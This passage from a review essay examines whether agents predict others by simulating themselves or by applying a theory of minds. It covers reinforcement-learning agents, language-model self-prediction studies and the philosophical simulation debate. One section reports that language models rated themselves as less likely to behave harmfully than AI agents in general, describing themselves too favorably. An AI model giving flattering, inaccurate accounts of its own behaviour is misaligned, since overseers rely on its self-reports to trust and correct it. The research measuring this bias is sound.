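2. After $B$ moves, $A$ runs its own network from $B$'s position, with the guessed goal in the place where its own goal usually goes.
3. $A$ compares the network's output with the move $B$ made. It then adjusts the guess, leaving the weights alone, to make that move more probable. It usually makes ten small adjustments per move.
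4. $A$ feeds the most likely goal back into the network, this time to choose its own move.
5. When the game ends, $A$ updates its weights according to the reward, which changes both how it acts and how it predicts.

Suppose $A$'s network gives stepping left a probability of 70 per cent when the goal is orange coins and 20 per cent when it is cyan coins. When $B$ steps left, $A$'s guess about $B$'s goal shifts towards orange.

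The second formula contains a small mistake about $B$. It uses $A$'s true goal, which $B$ can't see, in place of $B$'s guess about that goal. This builds some information leakage into the method.

Raileanu and colleagues tested this approach in three games. In the first, two agents collect coins of three colours, and each agent has one colour as its goal. Both receive the same reward, which is the sum of the squares of the number of coins the pair collects in each goal colour, minus the square of the number in the third colour. A pair that collects three coins in each goal colour and one in the third scores $9+9-1=17$. An agent that doesn't know its partner's goal can't tell which of the other two colours will reduce the reward.

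Agents using three other methods played the same games. The first method had no model of the partner. The other two learned to predict the partner's next move, either with an extra output on the agent's own network or with a separate network. None of these agents learned to tell the partner's colour from the harmful one, and they collected about as many coins of each. Those that predicted moves were right about half the time, but this did not help them choose coins. Agents that used their own network to infer the partner's goal collected clearly more coins of the partner's colour than of the harmful one, and earned more.

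In the second game, two agents competed for the ingredients of a recipe. The self-modelling agent won about 75 to 80 per cent of games against each rival, but lost heavily to an agent that knew its opponent's goal. In the third game, one agent had to stand on a switch to hold a door open while the other went through. The advantage was smaller here, partly because an agent must learn both roles before it can use its own policy to interpret a partner in either one. Across the three games, the agents settled on the correct goal in roughly 60 to 80 per cent of episodes.

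These results show that an agent can use its own policy to infer a similar agent's goal, but they don't show that this caused its advantage. None of the three agents it was compared with inferred a goal explicitly, so the advantage might have come from inferring goals at all, whatever the method. A fairer comparison would be with an agent that infers goals using a network trained on the partner's behaviour. The partners also had the same abilities and learned the same games together. Raileanu and colleagues left partners that differ from the self to future work.

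### Learning about others only by watching them

*Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) takes the opposite approach. Its observer, ToMnet, never acts in the world it watches, so it has no policy of its own to reuse there. Instead, it learns a separate function, $g$ in the terms of the first section. One part of ToMnet summarises an agent's behaviour in past episodes, a second summarises the agent's behaviour so far in the current one, and a third uses both summaries to predict what comes next.

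The researchers trained ToMnet on 120 agents of three kinds. Some were blind, some could see the squares around them but had no memory, and some had both sight and memory. They then tested it on 120 new agents. After watching a new agent for a few episodes, ToMnet predicted behaviour that suited the agent's kind. It predicted that blind agents would go on until they hit a wall and then turn, and that agents with sight and memory would explore. It also separated the agents without memory into two groups that the researchers had not known about, those that followed walls on the left and those that followed walls on the right.

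ToMnet also passed a version of the false-belief test. Objects in the grid sometimes swapped places when the agent was too far away to see. ToMnet received the whole grid as input, yet it predicted that these swaps would affect the agent's next move much less than swaps the agent could see. This held even when its training had included no swaps. But ToMnet did not learn a sharp limit to what the agent could see, and it somewhat overestimated the effect of distant swaps.

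An observer can therefore learn to predict agents with different senses and memories without using itself as a template, but it needs many examples. In a simpler experiment, ToMnet predicted agents of the kind it had trained on better than agents of other kinds, so it too relies on similarity, in its case between new agents and the ones it has already watched. Rabinowitz and colleagues suggested that future observers might also draw on their own experience.

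### Starting from oneself and then learning

An agent could combine the two methods, using itself as a first guess and replacing that guess as evidence comes in. Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, builds this into a general design. The definition has two levels. A learning process $\Phi_\tau$, which changes with experience, assigns a model to each class of agents $C$. That model then turns a situation $e$ into conclusions $o$ about an agent, such as what it intends or feels:

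$$\Phi_\tau: C \mapsto m_C, \qquad m_C: e \mapsto o.$$

Under one of eight principles for how the process should work, an observer with no evidence about another agent should simulate it using its own thinking, at least if the two seem similar enough. Over time the observer builds a separate model for each class of agents, and eventually for each individual it meets often.

Cuzzolin offers the design as a blueprint for future systems and supports it with earlier research. The definition doesn't require an observer to use itself as a starting point, and ToMnet would satisfy it too. Cuzzolin judges that reinforcement learning methods do not quite follow the principle of self-simulation, although the agents that Raileanu and colleagues built do.

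Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan (2026), in *Artificial Empathy*, ran a small experiment on the first half of this idea. They wanted a system to work out which moving thing in its surroundings is an agent, and what that agent is after, without labels for either. Their system begins with the weights of an agent that has already learned some other task. It imagines each action $a_i$ that a similar agent might take, estimates how likely that agent would be to choose it, and averages the predicted results:

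$$p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t)=\sum_i P(a_i)\; q(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_i).$$

It then adjusts its weights to bring this prediction closer to what happens next, with a penalty for moving far from its starting weights. The penalty amounts to a prior belief about the other agent centred on the self, $\mathcal{N}(\theta_A,\sigma^2)$, which has the same form as the one that described self-insertion in the Intentions Game.

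The starting agent had learned to collect food on a 15-by-15 grid. The system then watched an expert that had learned to reach the lower-left edge, and a decoy that moved at random. When Kuhn and colleagues let the system play the expert's game using the values it had inferred, it did far better than random movement after 35 episodes and came close to the expert's score. The starting agent and the expert differed only in their goals; they had the same type of network and the same possible moves. The researchers have not tested the method on less similar agents. They also do not report a comparison with a system that started from random weights, which would show how much the template helped. They ultimately aim to build an agent whose policy combines its own goals with those of others, but so far they have only proposed it.

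### When the same training produces different agents

Two agents with the same design can still behave differently. Agents that learn by playing with a fixed partner often coordinate badly with strangers, even when the strangers' training differed only in its random starting point. Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026) illustrate why with a signalling game in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*. One player sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends a letter from A to D, and the other has to guess the number. One pair may settle on B for 2 and C for 3, while another settles on C for 2 and B for 3. Because of this mapping mismatch, an agent that decoded a stranger's C by asking when it would send C itself could answer 3 when the stranger meant 2, even though the two share a design, a body and a goal.

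Ni and colleagues measure how alike two pairs of agents are by letting them swap partners. If $J(X,Y)$ is the score of $X$ playing with $Y$, and each pair consists of a first and a second player, the similarity is

$$\frac{J(A_1,B_2)+J(B_1,A_2)}{J(A_1,A_2)+J(B_1,B_2)}.$$

If both original pairs score 100 and the mixed pairs score 40 and 60, their similarity is 0.5. The researchers used this measure to sort partners in a cooking game into groups, and trained one specialist policy for each group. When a new partner arrived, networks trained on other partners' behaviour estimated which group it belonged to, and that group's specialist then played with it. With a full view of the kitchen, this method did at least as well in six of seven kitchens as a single policy trained on every partner. With a partial view, it did so in all seven.

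The result supports the second half of Cuzzolin's design, a separate model for each class of agents. It doesn't test the first half, because the networks that classified partners didn't use the agent's own policy.

Pitliya, Çatal and colleagues (2025), in *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference*, criticise earlier active-inference models for assuming that cooperating agents share one model of the world. Their agent keeps separate beliefs and goals for itself and its partner. In one task, two agents had to swap corners on a three-by-three grid. When neither agent modelled its partner, both headed for the centre and got stuck, whereas an agent that did model its partner expected this and went around. Because the failing agents did not anticipate their partner's plans at all, the comparison shows that modelling a partner helps, but not whether that model needs to differ from the agent's model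 of itself.

### Do language models know what they would do?

A language model could use itself as a template if it could run its own policy on a described situation and report the result. Its predictions should then fit its own behaviour better than they fit other models' behaviour. They should also be better than those of another model with the same information. Researchers call this advantage *privileged access*.

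*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Felix Binder and colleagues found in 2025 that a model trained to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations did so more accurately than a second model trained on records of the first one's behaviour. But the review calls the evidence mixed, and reports that in another study, models' judgements about whether sentences were grammatical tracked their own word probabilities no better than they tracked those of other models.

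Blandfort and Pawar (2026) ran a broader test in *Strangers to Themselves*. They used nine models and tested three of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning. They measured how often each model showed behaviours such as giving up a correct answer when a user objected, and how these rates varied between situations. They then had the models predict the rates. The table shows the average correlation between the predictions and a model's actual behaviour.

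| Source of the prediction | From a description of the situation | From the exact test questions |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answers about itself | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Its answers about AI agents in general | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves | 0.10 | 0.35 |

Asking a model about itself was no better than asking it about AI agents in general. When the models had the exact questions, their answers correlated with their own behaviour at 0.27 and with other models' at 0.25. The larger models showed no clear improvement, though the uncertainty is wide enough to hide a small one. However, models predicted less harmful behaviour from themselves than from AI agents in general.

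This looks more like theory theory than simulation. The models seem to apply general knowledge about how AI assistants behave, perhaps learned from text about them, and to describe themselves a little too favorably.

Blandfort and Pawar also tried something close to a real simulation. They ran each model on invented scenarios that resembled the test and counted what it did. The correlation with its behaviour on the real test was only 0.14, though it reached 0.56 on one of the nine evaluations. Each model was standing in for itself, so there could be no mapping mismatch. Apart from chance variation, the errors must have been input error, caused by differences between the invented scenarios and the real ones.

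Training can improve self-prediction without giving a model privileged access to itself. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, trained models to predict whether a change to a prompt would change a response. In one example, a model misdescribed the output of a short program in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the program's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". Training made models better at predicting such effects on their own behaviour. But when the researchers trained two small models on the same data, each predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other model predicted its own.

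*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), however, reports that a model's explanations of its own answers help an observer predict its behaviour more than explanations by models from other families do, even when those models are stronger. Part of this advantage may come from the model's access to its own written reasoning, but the advantage also appeared in a family of models that do not write out reasoning first.

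Similarity could explain some of these advantages. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes research in which models predicted other models better the more similar they were, with no extra advantage for predicting themselves. The self-as-template hypothesis predicts this pattern, but similar models have also learned similar things from similar text, so a shared theory might produce it too. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) examined tests in which a simple statistical classifier that saw only the input text did as well as the model did at reporting on itself, so a model could pass those tests without consulting its own workings.

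### Do language models project onto others?

A model's own position may affect its judgement of others even if the model can't describe its own behaviour well. In the negotiation experiment by Li and colleagues, changing a model's own points table changed its accuracy in judging a negotiator's priorities by 15.0 percentage points. Rewriting the negotiator's messages in a firmer or softer tone changed accuracy by 5.3 points, and calling the negotiator senior or junior made no difference to how often the model identified the top priority. The table had an effect whichever of two model families wrote the negotiator's messages, but a single model did all the judging.

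The models also seem to have assumed that their partners knew what they knew. Li and colleagues asked each negotiator's model what the partner believed the negotiator's top priority was. The model named the negotiator's true top priority in 68.8 per cent of cases, but the partner had identified it in only 51.2 per cent. This resembles the curse of knowledge in people. Still, the answers matched the partner's actual belief in 72.5 per cent of cases, so the models were not simply reporting their own knowledge. Li and colleagues think the answers matched mostly because both sides were reading the same conversation.

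It is less clear that this projection involves reusing a policy. The points table was part of the text the model read, and the model may have leaned towards the highest number in it without working out what it would do in the negotiator's place. To distinguish this kind of leakage from simulation, researchers could give a model preferences through training instead of in the prompt, and check whether its predictions about others shift in the same way as its own choices.

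In 2024, Marc Carauleanu and colleagues proposed *self-other overlap training*, which borrows the idea to make models more honest. It trains a model to use more similar internal activity when representing itself and others. Kuhn and colleagues say such training can produce behaviour that appears aligned with what people want, but they object that it rests mainly on intuition and depends on correctly identifying which internal activity represents the self and which represents others. Greater overlap wouldn't necessarily make a model better at predicting people, because it still has to keep track of what a user doesn't know.

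## Can simulating another mind be told apart from having a theory of minds?

With people, unlike with artificial agents, researchers have to infer from the predictions whether someone is simulating another mind or applying a theory. Correct predictions are of little help because either method can produce them, so most of the arguments in this debate are about the mistakes people make.

### Quirks that people don't know they have

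In *Second Thoughts on Simulation*, Stich and Nichols (1995) base their test on *cognitive penetrability*. A prediction is cognitively penetrable if the predictor's beliefs about psychology, or gaps in them, can affect it. Predictions from a theory should be penetrable, because gaps in the theory lead to mistakes. Such gaps should not affect a simulation, which uses the predictor's own decision process whether or not the predictor understands it. A simulation should therefore reproduce even quirks of choice that the predictor has never heard of.

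In 1975 the psychologist Ellen Langer reported that people who had picked their own lottery ticket wanted more money to give it up than people who had been handed one. Nichols, Stich and colleagues (1996), in *Varieties of Off-Line Simulation*, reproduced the effect and tested whether observers could predict it. They made two videotapes that differed only in whether a man chose his ticket or received it from the experimenter. Each observer watched one tape and predicted the man's selling price. Those who saw him choose his ticket did not predict a higher price than those who saw him receive it.

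Defenders of simulation reply that the observers fed the wrong inputs into their simulations. Anton Kühberger and colleagues failed to reproduce Langer's effect in four experiments. They suggested that the effect depends on a combination of details, such as how much the experimenter and the ticket holder interact, and that observers may have missed some of them. In *Choice Effects and the Ineffectiveness of Simulation*, Nichols, Stich and Leslie (1995) pointed out that the tape showed the whole procedure. People usually have no more information than this when they predict others in everyday life, so a method that needed more would rarely work.

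Nichols and colleagues also argued that it doesn't matter if the effect is hard to produce, since their own ticket holders had shown it. This argument is less convincing, because if the difference between their two groups of ticket holders was due to chance, the observers who predicted no difference were right.

Loewenstein and Adler provide a better case. They showed students a mug with their university's logo and asked them to imagine owning it and say how much money they would trade it for. One group's average was $3.73. Shortly afterwards, the same students received real mugs and real offers, and the average price they required rose to $5.40. Here the predictor and the target are the same person, so there can be no mapping mismatch. A simulationist has to say that imagining owning a mug doesn't produce the attachment that comes with owning it. That is plausible, but Nichols and colleagues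 ask why simulation would succeed as often as simulationists need it to if imagination fails in such a simple case.

Imagined inputs always differ from real ones, so a simulationist can blame the difference for any failed prediction. Stich and Nichols complain that this makes the theory untestable unless its defenders specify in advance which differences matter. They praise the psychologist Paul Harris for doing so. Harris discussed an experiment in which people took a test, were told that they were good or bad at a task, and kept believing it after hearing that the test was bogus. Students who read about this experiment mostly failed to predict the result. Harris suggested that the students had received the feedback and its retraction together, while the participants had time to believe the feedback before it was retracted. Stich and Nichols then gave a handful of students the two pieces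 of information separately, and most still predicted wrongly. They admit that this was no substitute for a controlled study.

Later results are more favourable to simulation. People choosing among equally good objects sometimes favour the one furthest to the right, and critics had claimed that observers fail to predict this. *The role of the position effect in theory and simulation* (Kuehberger, Kogler and colleagues, 2006) found that the bias appears only in one spatial arrangement, and that people predict it correctly when they have enough information to imagine the situation properly. In the gambling experiment, too, a distortion in people's own valuations carried over to some of their predictions, though they presumably hadn't noticed it. Predictions thus seem to reproduce some unnoticed biases but not others.

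The test also works in only one direction, because simulation isn't ruled out if people's false beliefs about psychology affect their predictions. Heal pointed out that a false belief can distort a simulation by supplying a wrong input, by changing the predictor's mood while it runs, or by making the predictor distrust the result. Stich and Nichols (1997) accepted this point in *Cognitive Penetrability, Rationality and Restricted Simulation*, but Heal agreed with them that such interference probably doesn't explain the failures with tickets and mugs.

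### Mistakes that fit a naive theory

Saxe (2005), in *Against simulation*, argues from the direction of people's mistakes that their errors about minds come from false beliefs about how minds work. The same reasoning applies to errors about motion. When a rubber ring comes off the end of a spiral waterslide just above a pool, it goes straight. Many people think it will keep curving through the air, but almost nobody expects it to curve the opposite way. Someone who tested the question with a scale model might also make errors, but they would scatter around the right answer. Errors in a single direction suggest a false belief about motion.

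One of Saxe's examples is an experiment by Ted Ruffman with four-year-olds. A child and an adult sat in front of a round dish of red and green beads and a square dish of yellow ones. They both knew that a bead from the round dish had gone into a bag, but only the child knew it was green. When asked what colour the adult thought it was, most children said red. A child who simulated the adult properly would say that the adult didn't know, and a child whose own knowledge leaked into the simulation would say green. Nobody said yellow, so the children weren't guessing. Saxe thinks they were applying a rule that someone who doesn't know something will get it wrong.

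Her best-known example from adults is Stanley Milgram's 1963 experiment, in which an experimenter told volunteers to give another person what they believed were increasingly strong electric shocks. Of the 40 volunteers, 26 went up to the strongest shock. Milgram had described the set-up to 14 students, and the most pessimistic of them expected only 3 people in 100 to go that far. Adults can also be too cynical about other people. In a study by Justin Kruger and Thomas Gilovich, married people tended to claim as much responsibility for bad events in the marriage as for good ones, but they expected their spouses to claim more of the good and less of the bad.

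Saxe accepts that wrong inputs can explain some errors, such as the curse of knowledge. But she argues that a simulationist also has to explain why the inputs would be wrong in these particular ways.

Short and Riggs (2016) try to do that in *Defending simulation theory against the argument from error*. They suggest that people often leave others' biases out of their simulations because they are not themselves in the emotional state that triggers those biases. Milgram's students were calm, while his volunteers were under pressure from a man in authority. This resembles the empathy gaps described earlier and explains why the students expected too little obedience. But in a later study by Günter Bierbrauer, which Stich and Nichols describe, people still greatly underestimated obedience after playing the volunteer's part in a vivid re-enactment. A simulationist can answer that acting the part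 doesn't produce the real pressure, but this claim is again hard to test.

The explanation works less well for the married couples. Short and Riggs point out that people remember their own deeds more easily than other people's, and so claim too much responsibility for good and bad events alike. They argue that the spouses failed to simulate this bias in each other. But that failure should have made their predictions too even-handed, and the spouses instead predicted a selfishness that their partners didn't show. They would have been more accurate if they had used their own responses as a template.

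Kruger and Gilovich also asked students to predict what the couples would say, and 83 per cent of the students explained at least one prediction by saying that people want to look good. This explanation sounds like a theory, though people's accounts of their own reasoning are not always reliable.

For the beads, Short and Riggs propose that the child simulates the adult by suppressing the fact that the bead is green. The child then considers "red or green" but is still suppressing "green", so only red remains. This explains the error without a rule about ignorance. Children's development could distinguish the two accounts. On Short and Riggs's account, the error should fade as children get better at controlling what they suppress, while on Saxe's it should fade when they learn that ignorant people can guess right.

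### Is a simulation a theory in disguise?

The arguments so far assume that simulation differs from theory, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett questioned in 1987. He argued that if he pretended to be a suspension bridge and asked himself what he would do when the wind blew, his answer would depend on how much he knew about bridges. He asked why pretending to have someone else's beliefs should be any different.

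According to *Mind in practice* (de Bruin, 2010), Goldman answers that a simulation can be driven by a process rather than a theory. When I pretend to be a bridge, I can only use my knowledge of bridges, because no part of me behaves like one. But I have a decision-making process like yours. If I start it from the same beliefs and desires as yours, it can reach your decision without my knowing how it works.

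A subtler version of the worry, which Heal credits to Davies, starts from tacit knowledge. We say speakers tacitly know a grammar if the processes behind their judgements are organised the way the grammar's rules are. By that standard, people might count as tacitly knowing the laws of folk psychology if their decision-making is organised the way those laws are and they use it to predict others. Simulation would then be one way of having a theory.

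The usual reply is that a system can use a process without representing it. A model waterslide obeys the laws of motion but contains no description of them. This matters in practice because a description can be false. Someone with a false theory of motion still comes off a real slide the same way a physicist does. Similarly, a person may have a false theory of how they make decisions, but the process that makes those decisions contains no description of itself that could be false. Calling the process a tacit theory doesn't change what the self-as-template hypothesis claims, which is that people predict others with $f$, the mapping that produces their own behaviour, rather than with a separate function $g$. Whether they do is still a question for experiments.

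Heal avoids the worry differently, by limiting what simulation has to explain. She applies it only where one thought leads to another because their contents make sense together. In an example from Stich and Nichols, Sven believes that all Italians like pasta and learns that Maria is Italian. To predict what he will conclude, I can suppose the same things and see what follows. I am then thinking about Maria and pasta, and don't need any laws about how beliefs cause other beliefs. Heal calls this *co-cognition*, or thinking about the same subject matter as the other person.

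This restriction also lets her explain the tickets and mugs. Choosing a ticket or owning a mug doesn't make it better, so the higher prices are not a rational response, and a simulation can't predict them.

Stich and Nichols object that Heal stretches "rational" to fit the results. In one experiment, people read about two travellers who had each reached the airport half an hour late. One learned that his flight had left on time, and the other that his had been delayed and had left only five minutes earlier. Of those asked, 96 per cent expected the second man to be more upset, and they were presumably right. Yet both men missed their flights and could have done nothing about it, so it's hard to see why his extra disappointment is more rational than being more attached to a mug because one owns it. If we call a response rational whenever people can predict it, the restriction to rational responses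 explains nothing.

They suggest that Heal drop the appeal to rationality and claim only that some mental processes respond to imagined beliefs and desires while others respond only to real ones. Researchers would have to find out which are which. This claim is more modest and more plausible, but it means failed predictions no longer favour either side. A theory theorist can say that the predictor's theory has a gap, and a simulationist can say that the process responds only to real beliefs and desires.

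### Do people know themselves first?

Goldman's version of simulation theory depends on something like the intuitive view that we know our own minds directly and other people's only by inference. The predictor has to recognise the state that the simulation produces, such as a decision or a fear, before attributing it to someone else. The philosopher Peter Carruthers argues instead that we know most of our own thoughts by turning on ourselves the same mindreading ability that we use on others, and that we interpret our own behaviour and circumstances much as an observer would.

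In *The happiness of the fish*, Saxe makes a related distinction between two ways people might use "the same mechanism" for themselves and others. They might understand other people's actions using the process that produces their own, as simulation theory claims, or they might use one theory of minds to explain both their own actions and other people's. The second could be true even if the first is false.

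Her evidence for a shared theory includes an experiment in which three-year-olds saw a crayon box and said there were crayons in it. They fetched a piece of paper to draw on, and then found that the box held candles. Most said they had thought all along that it held candles. When the experimenter asked why they had fetched the paper, they still didn't mention their earlier belief. One said the paper was there on the floor. Such children make the same mistake about other people's false beliefs.

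Adults can also be wrong about their own reasons. Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, and sometimes secretly handed them the other photograph. People rarely noticed. They explained why they had chosen a face they had rejected, with as much confidence and detail as when they explained their real choices.

Some mental states also have no feeling by which a person could recognise them. *The neural evidence for simulation is weaker than I think you think* (Saxe, 2009) gives the example of a man who goes to the gym on a Monday morning, finds it closed and remembers that it is a public holiday. Having forgotten the holiday doesn't feel like anything, although remembering it may be a conscious experience.

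These findings cast doubt on the idea that people first learn about their own minds and then extend this knowledge to others. They are much weaker evidence against the self-as-template hypothesis, which requires only that people use their own mapping, not that they know anything about it. The people who misexplained their choice of photograph had still chosen a face by some process, which they could perhaps have used to predict a friend's choice. Gordon accordingly rejects Goldman's requirement that predictors recognise their own states. In the default projection Gordon describes, they only have to leave their own facts and wants in place.

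Saxe thinks people use the shared theory to predict actions as well as to explain them, but most of this evidence is about how people explain what they have already done. A person could make decisions by one process, use the same process to predict others, and then explain everyone's behaviour with a theory. A simulator also needs a concept of a decision to attribute one to someone else, and that concept might well come from a theory. But predicting only what someone will do doesn't seem to require that concept.

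### Mixed accounts

Most people in the debate now accept some mixture of simulation and theory. Stich and Nichols describe one in which a predictor simulates another person's reasoning to find out what that person will believe, then applies a theory of how beliefs and desires lead to action. They also describe a theory that draws on the predictor's own mind. In their example, Nichols is asked in 1997 who Stich would think was president if Bill Clinton died. Nichols could use a theory of reasoning to answer "Al Gore", but he would need to know whether Stich believed that Gore was vice-president. The two had never discussed it, and the obvious solution is for Nichols to assume that Stich shares his own belief. Stich and Nichols conclude that the word "simulation" covers too many different things to be useful, and that researchers should ask which process people use for which kind of prediction.

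According to Saxe, Nichols and Stich proposed in their 2003 book *Mindreading* that we should presume people are simulating where they predict others accurately and not simulating where they predict badly. Saxe disagrees, because a naive theory survives only if it usually gives the right answer.

Goldman also came to hold the moderate view that simulation is the default method but not the only one. According to de Bruin, Goldman had accepted from the start that people often rely on learned generalisations, though he thought these came from earlier simulations.

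Someone simulating another person's mind can also use theory to estimate that person's inputs or to correct for differences between the two of them. Saxe accepts that such a mixture can account for the errors she describes, but points out that it is less simple than pure simulation, whose simplicity was much of its original appeal.

### Gordon's argument from planning

Gordon defends the simpler view with an argument based on a computer model by Chris Baker, Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum. The model infers people's goals by *inverse planning*, which means working backwards from an action to the goal that would best explain it. By Bayes' rule,

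$$P(\text{goal}\mid\text{action}) \propto P(\text{action}\mid\text{goal})\,P(\text{goal}).$$

Suppose a woman steps to the left before a puddle. She may want to keep her feet dry or to look in a shop window on that side, and before she steps, an observer thinks the two motives equally likely. If someone who wanted dry feet would step left nine times out of ten, and someone who wanted to see the window would do so three times out of ten, the probability that she wants dry feet is $0.9/(0.9+0.3)$, or 75 per cent.

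The calculation doesn't depend on where the 0.9 and 0.3 come from. Baker and colleagues interpret their model as containing a theory of how people plan, but they acknowledge that an observer could get the same numbers by running their own planning process. Gordon sees this as another case in which observers who use themselves as stand-ins don't need a theory. He adds that a reused planner could work directly with the motor activity that watching someone else move produces in the observer.

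This shows that inverse planning is compatible with simulation, but the argument from economy is weaker than it looks. Stich and Nichols point out that a simulator needs no separate information about planning, but does need extra machinery to feed in imagined inputs and keep the resulting decisions from turning into actions. A mind that uses a theory needs the information, but can apply the same general reasoning it uses for everything else. Goldman replies that people already have the extra machinery, because they use it to plan for situations that may never arise, such as which route to take if the group picks a certain restaurant. Stich and Nichols answer that such planning might itself rely on a theory or on ordinary problem-solving.

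Gordon also cites evidence that watching someone else's movement interferes with one's own, especially when the other person is reaching for a visible goal. This suggests that acting and watching compete for the same resources, but not that the observer uses those resources to infer the goal.

### Observations that would separate the views

The most direct test is the gambling experiment, which tested whether a hidden change in people's own decision-making affected their predictions of others. A stronger version would need a manipulation that clearly changes people's own choices.

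As another test, Stich and Nichols suggest looking for people with brain damage who make bizarre decisions, or can hardly decide at all, but still predict other people's decisions normally. Such patients would be strong evidence against simulation. Patients who had lost both abilities would be weaker evidence for it, as with feeling and recognising emotions.

Researchers can also vary how much the predictor sees. Someone who uses a theory should benefit from seeing both versions of a choice side by side, since the contrast shows which detail matters. Someone who simulates should do at least as well with only one version, because the person choosing also sees only one. Such experiments have pointed to theory for some choices and simulation for others.

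Brain scans could help if they compared activity while people predict someone's choice with activity while they make their own. Saxe reports that a region near the junction of the temporal and parietal lobes responds when people think about someone's beliefs, and that this region is separate from those involved in performing and watching actions. That is evidence against explaining belief attribution by mirroring. But simulating someone's choice would reuse the predictor's decision-making process, not their motor system. The experiment in which people chose sums of money for themselves or a partner compared activity with that during the predictor's own decisions. Its result is consistent with reuse, though a scan can't show whether the same neurons were active.
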